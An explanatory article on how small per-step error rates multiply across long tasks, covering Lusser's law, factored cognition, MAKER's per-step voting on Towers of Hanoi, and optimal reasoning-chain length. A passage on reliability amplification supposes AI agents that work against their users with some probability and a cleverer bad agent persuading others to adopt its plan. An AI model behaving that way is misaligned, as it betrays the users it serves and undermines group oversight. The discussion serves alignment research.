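# How Small Error Rates Multiply When a Task Is Split into Many Steps

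## What happens to a final answer when every step can go wrong?

If a final answer depends on N steps, and each step is right with probability p independently of the others, the answer is right with probability p to the power N. This is the product rule from elementary probability. When each step is right 99% of the time, the answer is right about 90% of the time with ten steps and about 37% of the time with a hundred. Missile engineers used the rule in the 1950s to estimate whether a machine with hundreds of parts would fly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, later encountered it in proposals to answer hard questions by splitting them into many small ones.

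### A question as a tree

Suppose a family of four wants to know whether a trip is cheaper by train or by car. They split the question into what the train tickets cost and what the drive costs. A booking site lists the tickets at 120 euros. Whoever is working out the drive splits it again into fuel (70 euros) and tolls (20 euros), adds them, and passes back a total of 90 euros. Someone then compares 90 with 120 and concludes that the car is cheaper.

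That is a decomposition tree. It starts with one question, called the root, which is split into subquestions. Some of those are split again, and the answers are passed back up to the root. Every question in the tree, including the root, is a node, and a question that someone answers without splitting it further is a leaf. This tree has five nodes, and three of them (tickets, fuel, tolls) are leaves.

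A step is one unit of work that can be right or wrong. In a tree, each node is one step, which is finding an answer at a leaf and choosing subquestions and combining their answers at any higher node. The per-step accuracy, p, is the chance that a step comes out right given correct inputs, and the per-step error rate, e, is 1 − p. N is the number of steps the final answer depends on, which is five for the family.

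The words "given correct inputs" mean that a step isn't blamed for an error it receives. If the toll lookup wrongly returns 60, the person above it will correctly add 70 and 60 and pass up 130, and the family will take the train. That conclusion is wrong, but only the lookup failed out of the five steps.

### Deriving the product rule

The derivation is easiest for a chain, in which each step works on the result of the step before. The first step comes out right with chance p. Among the cases where it does, a fraction p also get the second step right, which leaves p × p. Each further step keeps a fraction p of what is left, so after N steps

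P(all N steps right) = p^N = (1 − e)^N.

When the error rate e is small, (1 − e)^N is close to exp(−eN), which is easier to use. Here exp is the exponential function, and e is still the error rate, not Euler's number. The approximation works because ln(1 − e) equals −e − e²/2 − …, and the first term is nearly the whole sum when e is small. Dropping the other terms always makes the result slightly too high. At p = 0.99, the exact values for 10, 100 and 364 steps are 0.904, 0.366 and 0.0258, and the approximate values are 0.905, 0.368 and 0.0263.

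In this approximation, the chance of a run without mistakes depends only on eN, the average number of mistakes per run. A hundred steps with a 1% error rate and ten thousand steps with a 0.01% error rate both average one mistake, so either run has about a 37% chance of finishing without any. How reliable each step must be therefore depends on how many steps there are.

A tree changes nothing in this calculation except that N is harder to see. Take a full tree, in which every node above the bottom has b subquestions, and the splitting goes on for d levels below the root. There is one root, then b nodes, then b², and so on down to b^d leaves, which adds up to

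N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

Working from the top down gives the same result. A tree of depth d is free of error only if the root's step is correct and each of the b smaller trees below it is free of error, so its chance of being error-free is p times the b-th power of the chance for a tree of depth d − 1. With three branches and p = 0.99, each added level cubes that chance and multiplies the result by 0.99.

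| Depth d (b = 3) | Nodes N | Root accuracy at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 13 | 87.8% |
| 3 | 40 | 66.9% |
| 4 | 121 | 29.6% |
| 5 | 364 | 2.6% |

Splitting a task into three parts at each of five levels makes a tree of 364 nodes, 243 of them leaves. If each node has a 1% chance of error, then under the product rule the root is right about one time in forty. No path from a leaf to the root is longer than six steps, but the root depends on all the paths.

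### What is always true, and what the rule adds

The chance that all N steps are right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, times the chance that the third is right given that the first two were, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any steps.

When one event affects the chance of another, the chance that both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace lists this among the basic principles of probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), and gives an example with three urns, A, B and C. Two hold only white balls and one holds only black, but nobody knows which is which. The chance of drawing white from C is 2/3. If that happens, the black urn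 must be A or B, so the chance of drawing white from B is 1/2. The chance of drawing white from both C and B is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Multiplying 2/3 by 2/3, as if the draws were independent, would wrongly give 4/9.

To get from the chain rule to "the final answer is right with probability p^N" takes three further assumptions:

- Independence: whether one step fails tells nothing about whether another does.
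- Equal rates: every step has the same per-step accuracy p.
- Every error is fatal: one wrong step anywhere makes the final answer wrong.

The formula holds if each step has chance p of being right given that every earlier step was right, so the steps need not be independent. What happens after a first mistake doesn't affect the chance of having made none. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies procedures in which a language model keeps intermediate results that pass a check. It applies the chain rule under this same condition to get a product-form guarantee that allows later steps to depend on earlier ones. But multiplying accuracies measured separately for each step does require independence, or something close to it. The paper's experiments pair mathematics problems from different subjects to reduce overlap, but it still doesn't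 treat success on the two as independent, since things like shared formatting could link them.

The assumption of equal rates is the mildest of the three. If the steps have different accuracies, their product replaces p^N, and setting p to their geometric mean gives the same overall accuracy.

The assumption that every error is fatal matters most. Without it, p^N is still the chance of a flawless run, but a run with errors can also end in the right answer. If the family's toll lookup returns 25 instead of 20, the drive comes to 95 and the answer is still to take the car. As long as flawless work guarantees a right answer, dropping the assumption can only raise the accuracy at the root, sometimes by a lot. The family's root question has two possible answers, so a coin toss would be right half the time. If a 364-node tree ended in a question like that, 2.6% would be far too low a forecast of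 how often its answer was right, though still a good forecast of how often the tree contained no mistakes.

### Missiles and Lusser's law

Laplace also described this power law, in an essay that grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. In his example, a story passes through twenty witnesses, each of whom hears it from the one before and is reliable nine times in ten. The chance that the story survives is 0.9^20, which is less than 1/8. Laplace compared the effect to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass, and complained that historians ignored it. He made an exception for pure mathematics, where he thought even the most distant consequences were as certain as the first principles. He held that wherever each inference follows only probably from the last, error eventually becomes more likely than truth. If each step is 99% reliable, this happens at the 69th step.

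Engineers call this rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War. Under the law, the reliability of a system "in series", which works only if every component works, is the product of the components' reliabilities. Accounts differ on who discovered it and when. Høyland and Rausand (1994) report in *A brief history of reliability* that the first ten V-1s all failed, and that Lusser, called in as a consultant, quickly derived the law. Jones (2015) writes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that Lusser demonstrated it after the war, in Wernher von Braun's rocket programme at Huntsville, Alabama, and that it probably drew on a colleague's earlier V-1 work.

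A textbook footnote that Technocrazed reproduces credits the mathematician Erich Pieruschka with helping to formulate the law. It also says that the designers mistakenly assumed the system was as reliable as its weakest component and then, when that proved too optimistic, as reliable as the average component. With four components at 99% and one at 90%, the weakest-link rule gives 90%, the average gives 97%, and multiplying all five reliabilities gives 86%. The average was the worse guess because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor.

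Whoever was first, the arithmetic was in use in the United States by July 1952, the year before Lusser reached Huntsville. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components 5% of the time. Carhart stated that the series assumption, that any one failure makes the whole system fail, applied to missiles. A piloted aircraft carries standby components and a copilot, so one failure need not bring it down. If two guidance systems each work 75% of the time and the second takes over when the first fails, the aircraft has working guidance about 94% of the time.

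N in the product rule counts only the steps on which the result depends, so a full list of steps or parts can overstate it. By Carhart's figures, the V-2 rocket had about 30,000 parts and a combat reliability of 75 to 80%. If the rocket had needed every part to work, each could have failed only about once in 100,000 flights. Wartime German industry may have achieved that for some parts, but it is easier to believe that many parts could fail without stopping the rocket.

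Lusser himself drew a wrong conclusion from the law. Reid Collins, a reporter who interviewed him in the mid-1950s, recalls in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* that Lusser ruled out a human journey to the moon because too much could go wrong. He died in January 1969, and Apollo 11 landed that July. According to Jones, calculations for Apollo used conservative failure rates for the components and produced a very small and incorrect chance of success, which led NASA to play down numerical reliability analysis. The multiplication was correct, but a high power magnifies any pessimism in the rate. For a thousand parts in series, changing the assumed failure rate from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand lowers the forecast chance of success from 90% to 37%.

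### Factored cognition

In AI alignment the rule bears on a proposal that the non-profit Ought set out in a talk in May 2018. A later primer, Ought's *Factored Cognition*, defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning and learning into many small and mostly independent tasks. ("Independent" there means that people can do the tasks separately. It is no promise that their errors are statistically independent, since two people who never speak can share a misconception.)

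In the version from the talk, each question goes to a different person, who has perhaps fifteen minutes and sees only that question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. Other people answer those subquestions under the same terms. Each question has a budget, which limits the size of the tree of questions. The system records every action, and an AI system can then learn to imitate them.

Splitting a task into steps is attractive for alignment because it makes the reasoning visible. A developer who trains an AI system only on whether its final outputs are good never observes what the system is trying to do. If the system instead works through the kinds of small steps that people endorse, any bad outcome must result from a sequence of endorsed steps. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point.

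This requires large trees. In the talk's simplest scheme, every round of improvement adds a level, which roughly doubles the size of the tree. Ten levels of splitting in two make 2,047 nodes, and at 99% accuracy per step, the chance that all of them are right is about one in a billion. Ought deliberately accepted exponentially large trees because it planned to train a fast system to approximate their results rather than run them in full. It also expected the answer at the root to become "increasingly correct and helpful" as a tree grew.

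With p held fixed, the product rule predicts the reverse. Ought's expectation can still be right if splitting makes each piece easier, so that p rises with N, or if people higher up catch mistakes from below. The talk mentions this danger when discussing handing the human steps over to algorithms. An algorithm that makes several choices in a row needs very few false positives (cases where it acts although it should have left the decision to a person), because even a fairly low rate "could cascade into sequences of inappropriate actions".

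The same arithmetic applies to language models, even when nobody builds a tree. They generate text autoregressively, which means they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text so far. A worked solution is then a chain, and some critics have argued that long outputs are therefore bound to go wrong. Liu and colleagues count the steps in a chosen breakdown of the problem instead of tokens, and the model generates each step from the problem and everything it has already written. For part of their analysis, they assume that the accuracy of a complete run of N steps falls as exp(−λN), where λ is a positive constant for the given model. This is the exponential form of the product rule, with λ in place of the error rate e.

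## How reliable must each step be, and can that be reached?

Solving the product rule for p gives the accuracy that each step needs. If the final answer must be right with probability R, then

p = R^(1/N), which for small error rates means e ≈ −ln(R)/N.

Here −ln(R) is the highest average number of mistakes per run that meets the target R: about 0.69 for R = 50%, 0.105 for 90% and 0.010 for 99%. That average is N times the error rate per step, so a task with ten times as many steps needs an error rate ten times lower. The table gives the highest error rate that meets each target.

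| Steps N | R = 50% | R = 90% | R = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 995 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,490 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.44 million | 1 in 9.49 million | 1 in 99.5 million |

At 99% accuracy per step, the root of the 364-node tree is correct only 2.6% of the time. For the root to be correct 90% of the time, the error rate can be no higher than about one in 3,450 steps, roughly 35 times lower than at 99% accuracy. Even a 50% chance of a correct root requires an error rate of at most about one in 525 steps.

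### Horizon length

The same equation also gives the longest task that a fixed accuracy allows. Let H be the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s. Then p^H = s, and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

This is the horizon length, and s is usually 50%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the formula under the product rule's three assumptions. (Their experiments then showed accuracy changing in the course of a task.)

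Raising p from 80% to 90% lengthens the 50% horizon from about 3 steps to between 6 and 7. Raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is nearly equal to e, so the horizon is about 0.69/e. The increase in the horizon therefore depends on the ratio by which the error rate falls, and going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten.

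Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. For the horizon to double every period, per-step accuracy p must be 2^(−1/2^t) after t periods, so the required gains in p soon become tiny. Doubling the horizon from 1,024 to 2,048 steps requires raising p from 99.932% to 99.966%, a difference too small to notice on a test of a few hundred questions.

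The horizon also depends on s. For any p close to 1, the horizon at 99% reliability is about 1/69 of the horizon at 50%. A system that completes 690-step tasks half the time can complete tasks of only about ten steps 99% of the time.

### The cost of proving a low error rate

Suppose a developer tests n steps and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

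n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below e takes about 3/e trials without a single error. For the 364-node tree at 90%, that is about 10,350 trials, each with a known correct answer. If one error turns up, the total rises to about 16,400. A system whose error rate only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of getting through 10,350 trials without an error, and a system with a tenth of that error rate still makes at least one error about a quarter of the time.

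Testing the whole tree takes about the same amount of work. By the same formula, 29 runs that all end in the right answer show that the root is right at least 90% of the time, and 29 runs contain 10,556 steps. With whole runs, the developer needs only 29 known answers instead of thousands and doesn't have to assume anything about how errors combine. But people often split up a question because nobody can check its answer directly, and then they can only test single steps.

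Published evaluations are often far smaller than this. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three language models could read a chemical's official hazard codes from a web page. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs on substances with two or more codes. Zero errors in 70 independent trials would rule out only error rates above about 4%, and at 4% per step, a 17-step task has a 50% chance of finishing without an error.

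The 70 runs were also not independent, because they were seven substances submitted ten times each. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed 7 of its 69 runs, all on the same substance. If each substance counts as one trial, seven trials without a failure rule out only error rates above 35%. Tunctürk and colleagues got a similar result by another method. Their highest estimate of GPT-5-mini's error rate, averaged over substances with one code and with several, was 3.6% when they counted every run and 33.5% when they counted each substance once.

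### Repeating a step

If a single attempt at a step is not reliable enough, combining several may be. Suppose three workers, each with error rate e, do every step independently and the majority answer is used. In the worst case, workers who err all give the same wrong answer, so the step fails whenever at least two err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. At e = 1% this is 0.03%, or one in 3,360, which is almost what the 364-node tree needs. Tripling the work at every node would raise the accuracy at the root from 2.6% to just under 90%.

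Engineers build circuits that use majority voting, with gates that output the majority of their inputs. Majority voting depends on errors being independent, correct workers giving matching answers, and the votes always being counted correctly.

Alignment researchers face a harder version of this problem, which they call reliability amplification. The goal is to make an AI agent (a system that chooses actions) much less likely to work against its users' interests without giving up much of its ability. Suppose an agent serves its users except for a 1% chance that it works against them. A stronger agent made of ten such agents may go wrong if any of the ten does, which can raise the chance of failure to nearly 10%. After a few more rounds of combining agents, failure is close to certain.

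In one scheme, three agents talk and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each agent has a chance e of being bad. The scheme has no defence against two bad agents, but the chance of that is only about 3e². The chance of exactly one bad agent is about 3e. If the good agents couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, and the overall chance of failure would still be e. The scheme therefore improves on a single agent only if good agents recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always do, the failure rate falls to about 3e².

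Combining agents and voting can then alternate. Suppose that combining multiplies the failure rate by ten and voting turns a rate x into 3x². One round then turns a failure rate e into 3(10e)², or 300e². If e starts at 0.1%, it falls to 0.03%, and further rounds reduce it more. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 3%. The rate falls only if it starts below 1 in 300. If good agents only sometimes recognise each other's proposals, voting may only divide the failure rate by a constant, which must then be larger than the factor by which combining multiplies it.

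Voting on actions is harder than voting on sums because there may be many acceptable actions. If each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents with good answers can't agree on one of them, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Long plans have a similar problem. Three good agents may have three different plans in mind, and adopting one agent's first move commits the group to a plan that the other two may not know how to continue. They would have to agree on a plan first, which takes time away from the task, and a bad agent that is much cleverer than the others may persuade them to accept its plan.

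The scheme also assumes that an agent's chance of failing is small on every input. If most copies fail on a particular question, a vote among them makes failure on that question more likely.

### MAKER: one step per call, and a vote on each

The best-known demonstration that voting can carry a language model through a very long task is MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combine three measures:

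- Each call to the model handles one step and sees only what that step requires.
- The system samples answers to the step until one answer has k more votes than any other, and then moves on.
- Before the vote, the system throws away any response that is unusually long or in the wrong format, and samples again.

The success formula comes from the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one is ahead by a set amount. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and that all wrong samples give the same rival answer, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the rival wins, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. Every winning sequence pairs off with a losing one in this way, so the total chances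 of losing and winning have the same ratio. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and it does so on all N steps with probability

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−N).

With p = 0.99 and a million steps, a flawless run is practically impossible at k = 1, where the first sample is accepted and the plain product rule applies. The chance is still below one in 10^44 at k = 2, but it rises to about 36% at k = 3 and about 99% at k = 4, because each extra vote of required lead divides a step's error rate by about 99. The extra sampling is modest. When p is well above one half, a race to a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is 4.1 samples per step at k = 4.

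Raising k by one divides the error rate by a fixed factor, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of N. At p = 0.99, a 90% chance of success requires k = 4 for a million steps and k = 5 for a billion. The total number of calls grows as N ln N. A less accurate model can also reach this target, but the number of samples it needs rises steeply as p approaches one half. For a million steps, p = 0.9 requires k = 8 and ten samples per step, while p = 0.6 requires k = 40 and 200 samples per step. If p is below one half and there is only one rival answer, voting is more likely to select the wrong answer than the right one.

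Meyerson and colleagues also considered calls that handle m steps instead of one. Votes then count only when whole blocks match, and a longer block is more likely to contain an error. Even if the vote is only between the correct block and its most likely rival, the cost per step of a usable vote rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, this factor is 1.1 for blocks of ten steps, 2.7 for blocks of a hundred and about 23,000 for blocks of a thousand. At p = 0.9, it is already 34,000 for blocks of a hundred. The growth is exponential, but an accurate model can take several steps per call with little added cost.

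### A million moves without an error

The test was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that reasoning models that wrote out their whole solution had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which require at least 255 moves.

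In MAKER, each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place.

Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps, then used the formula to estimate what a full run would cost with each. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Reasoning models were so much more expensive per token that some would have cost more even if they had never made an error. For a 95% chance of success with gpt-4.1-mini, the formula gave k = 3, which implies a measured error rate between one in 4,500 and one in 275. They report a rate of around one in a thousand for responses of normal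 length. At that rate, the model would make about a thousand mistakes in a full run without voting.

The run had no errors. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. This decline is better evidence for the method than the flawless result, because one flawless run rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%.

Errors did cluster, though. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. Discarding both kinds of response hardly changed the average error rate,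 but it removed some of the cases where both votes were wrong. In the run itself, they discarded any response over 750 tokens.

An earlier check had missed the clustering. Two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common, which the paper takes as a sign that errors were independent enough for its cost estimates. But with an error rate of one in a thousand, two independent runs would both fail on the same step only about once in a million steps. By the 3/e rule, 10,000 steps without a shared error rule out only shared-error rates above three in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate that independence predicts.

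Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but many responses took the first disk in a list to be the top one and so made the same illegal move. Sample responses show that they wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two answers.

### Known plans and single right answers

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to devise one. Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Every step had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a simple program could compare votes by checking whether they were identical. Each call required only the current position of the disks and the last move.

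In most tasks, passing work from one call to the next loses some information. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compare this loss with the errors a model makes when its context (the text it has to take into account) gets too long. They had a model reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. They measured the two effects separately and used the results to predict that handing over to a fresh agent every five steps would start to help at around ten steps. The divided system did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they ran no tasks short enough to test the predicted crossover.

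Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond supplied plans with long multiplication. Agents split each problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine the results, while other agents voted on both the splits and the answers. This produced a decomposition tree with a vote at every node. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a single right answer, but an agent that splits up an open-ended question faces the same difficulty as in reliability amplification, which is that good answers may not match.

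### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a follow-up, found a puzzle on which the method fails after fewer than 200 moves. It tested several models on Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Again the prompt contained the optimal strategy, and each call made one move. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping.

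| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per step | With voting (k = 3) | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

On Towers of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping it was close to zero for most moves but over 50% for a few, because the model miscounted long rows of identical checkers when it wrote down the new position. Voting can't help with a step like that. If one wrong answer comes up 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the right answer wins 23% of races at k = 3 and under 2% at k = 10. Because each call receives only the current position, later calls can't detect the mistake.

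This problem doesn't show up in the average error rate, because two hard steps among 168 barely change the average. Yet the chance of finishing is at most the product of the chances of getting through those two steps. Assuming that every step is equally accurate is misleading here, because raising k makes the easy steps more reliable and the hard ones less reliable.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores some of the context that MAKER removes. If several independent answers to a step agree, their system accepts that answer. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on the moves those plans give for the disputed step. A move that is hard to get right in isolation is often easier in the middle of a sequence. With 13 checkers per side, this succeeded in 76% of runs on a puzzle where isolated steps failed, but it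 used four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The method still fails when every sample gives the same wrong answer. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers, this happened often enough that the researchers had to raise the number of samples at each step from 17 to 70.

Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might get some of those steps right, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this. They also suggested, without testing it, that numbering the checkers would prevent the miscounting, since models had much less trouble with the disks in Towers of Hanoi, which are numbered.

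### What voting can't remove

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a general result that explains these failures. As the number of samples from one model grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. Repeated sampling therefore corrects occasional mistakes but not those the model makes most of the time.

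In Anchan and Sen's worked example, each step has a chance ρ that all samples succeed or fail together, so no number of samples can bring the step's error rate below ρe, where e is the error rate of a single sample. With e = 1% and ρ = 0.1, this floor is one error in a thousand. That caps the 364-node tree's chance of success at about 69% and rules out a million-step task. A 90% chance of completing a million steps with e = 0.1% would require ρ to be no more than about one in 10,000.

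Analyses of designs that resemble MAKER often don't account for samples making the same mistake. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that also splits tasks into small actions and votes on each. Its analysis assumes that errors are independent and that samples that err seldom give the same wrong answer. These assumptions fit most steps in Towers of Hanoi reasonably well, but they fit the hard steps in Checkers Jumping poorly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's voting structurally matches the cross-checks in its own theory, but that theory covers only missing messages, not confidently wrong ones.

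The mechanism that counts the votes can also fail, and adding more models can't bring the system's failure rate below that of the mechanism. In the hazard-code experiment, Tunctürk and colleagues combined their three models by majority vote. On substances with several codes, the vote failed in 1 run of 70, compared with 0 of 70 for the best model alone, 7 of 69 for the middle one and 30 of 70 for the worst. They calculated that if the voting mechanism failed 5% of the time, the three-model vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

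This hardly matters for Towers of Hanoi, because MAKER compares answers with a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether two prose answers mean the same thing. If that judge picked the wrong winner once in every 3,450 steps on average, accuracy on the 364-node tree would fall to about 90%, even if the voters never made a mistake.

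## Does the prediction depend on what counts as a step?

MAKER made one move per call, and Meyerson and colleagues took that definition of a step as given. Few tasks have such an obvious unit. A written proof might be treated as forty sentences, eight lemmas or a single argument, and someone has to choose the number of steps, N, before the product rule can give an answer.

Regrouping the steps doesn't by itself change the prediction. If a task has 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, a block of ten is right 0.99^10 = 90.4% of the time, and all ten blocks are right (0.99^10)^10 = 0.99^100 = 36.6% of the time. If we define the loss of a step as −ln(p), multiplying accuracies means adding losses, so when the loss per unit of work is constant, the total is the same however the work is divided. The forecast goes wrong only when the accuracy p and the step count N refer to different units.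 Someone who measures 90.4% on blocks of ten but then counts 100 steps will forecast 0.004% instead of 37%.

### When splitting a step helps

The loss per unit of work is seldom constant, and when it varies, the prediction depends on the size of a step. Splitting a step helps if its loss is greater than the combined loss from its parts and the split itself.

Suppose the family from the first example could guess the total cost of the drive and be right 85% of the time, while separate lookups of fuel and tolls are each right 97% of the time. Both lookups are right 94% of the time, but the family also has to choose the right subquestions and add up the answers. If they do that correctly 95% of the time, splitting the question raises accuracy from 85% to 89%. If they do it correctly only 90% of the time, accuracy falls slightly below the 85% they would get by guessing.

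*Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems* distinguishes three ways that splitting a question can fail. The subquestions may not add up to the original question (as when the family forgot parking), an answer to one of them may be wrong, or someone may combine correct answers incorrectly. Making several alternative attempts, by contrast, makes failure less likely, as a standby guidance system does in an aircraft, though someone still has to recognise the right answer.

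For a chain, Anchan and Sen work out how much one agent should do before handing over to the next. In an illustrative version of their ledger task, the loss is 0.009 on the first transaction and grows by 0.002 with each further transaction in the agent's context. Each handover costs 0.02, and the length of the summary that the next agent receives adds 0.0015 to every later step. With these figures, the chance of getting a ledger of 100 transactions entirely right is as follows:

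| Transactions per agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (a single agent) | 0.002% |

Handovers cause most of the loss when the pieces are very small, and crowded context causes most of it when they are very large. If each agent takes m steps and each handover adds a loss of h, handovers add h/m per step. If the loss from context grows by a with each step an agent takes, it adds an average of about am/2 per step. The total is smallest when these two terms are equal, at m = √(2h/a), which is about 4.5 here. If context has no effect on accuracy, a is zero and handovers only add loss.

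The effect of context length can depend on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave the model gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, after varying amounts of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% as the context grew from about 100 tokens to 63,000. But the instructions at the top also asked for a final line in a set format, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. At the longest setting, 51 responses lacked the line, and 47 of those still had the right number. Splitting this task is therefore worthwhile only if the final line is needed, for example because a program has to read it, and only once the context is long enough for the model to start omitting it.

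Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied only the number of workers who shared a fixed set of five subtasks. Together, the subtasks determined how value-added tax applies to a sale between countries. One worker doing all five was right 72% of the time, two or three workers 83%, and five workers 77%. The single worker often went wrong early, when deciding which country's rules applied. Five workers rarely made that mistake, but 39 of their 46 wrong runs first failed at the last subtask, where one worker had to reconcile the other workers' records. The results are consistent with an intermediate number of workers being best, but they don't establish it. The experiment used 40 invented cases with five runs each, and the 95% interval for the advantage of two workers over five was −0.5 to +12.5 percentage points, which includes zero.

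Santos also replaced one record in each case with a false one in the correct format. Accuracy fell by 32 points with one worker and by 46 to 49 points with several. When several workers share a case, each sees only part of it and has less to check a record against.

Splitting a task does the most harm when the steps must happen in strict order and a handover brings no new information. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites results from the planning benchmark PlanCraft, where every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

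### The best length for a chain of reasoning

The same trade-off arises when a language model writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, consider a problem with T operations that a model solves in N steps. At each step the model must pose the right subproblem, and it fails to do so with probability T/C, however many steps there are. It must also solve the subproblem, and there it fails with probability T/(NM), which shrinks as the pieces get smaller. M stands for the model's ability, and C for the hardest task its training covers. Up to a constant factor, accuracy is

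A(N) = [(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N.

If posing the subproblems never failed, more steps would always raise accuracy, because (1 − x/N)^N rises with N towards exp(−x). But each step also multiplies accuracy by 1 − T/C, so too many steps lower it. With T/M = 0.5, T/C = 1% and the constant set to 1, accuracy is 50% with one step, 56% with four, 54% with ten and 37% with fifty.

Wu and colleagues give the exact optimal number of steps. When T/C is small, it is roughly √(TC/2)/M. Making the task four times as large then about doubles both the optimal number of steps and the size of each step, while doubling the model's ability halves the optimal number.

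They tested this by training small GPT-2 models on long sums, with worked solutions that did different amounts of addition per step. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers. They then trained one model further on sums with 24 additions, rewarding only right answers, and its solutions shifted towards five steps, the length with the highest accuracy (96%).

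The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length was 14 steps for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they used (1.5 billion parameters) and 4 steps for the largest (72 billion). The largest model's 4-step solutions were correct up to 40 percentage points more often than its longest ones. However, picking the best length after seeing the results overstates its advantage. A solution may also be long because the model had already made a mistake.

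Later work has found similar patterns. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length across many models and ten kinds of task. According to *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length rises with difficulty and falls with model size in three model families. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the one with the shortest reasoning raised scores by an average of 2 to 16 points over a random pick, while choosing the longest lowered them by 5 to 19 points.

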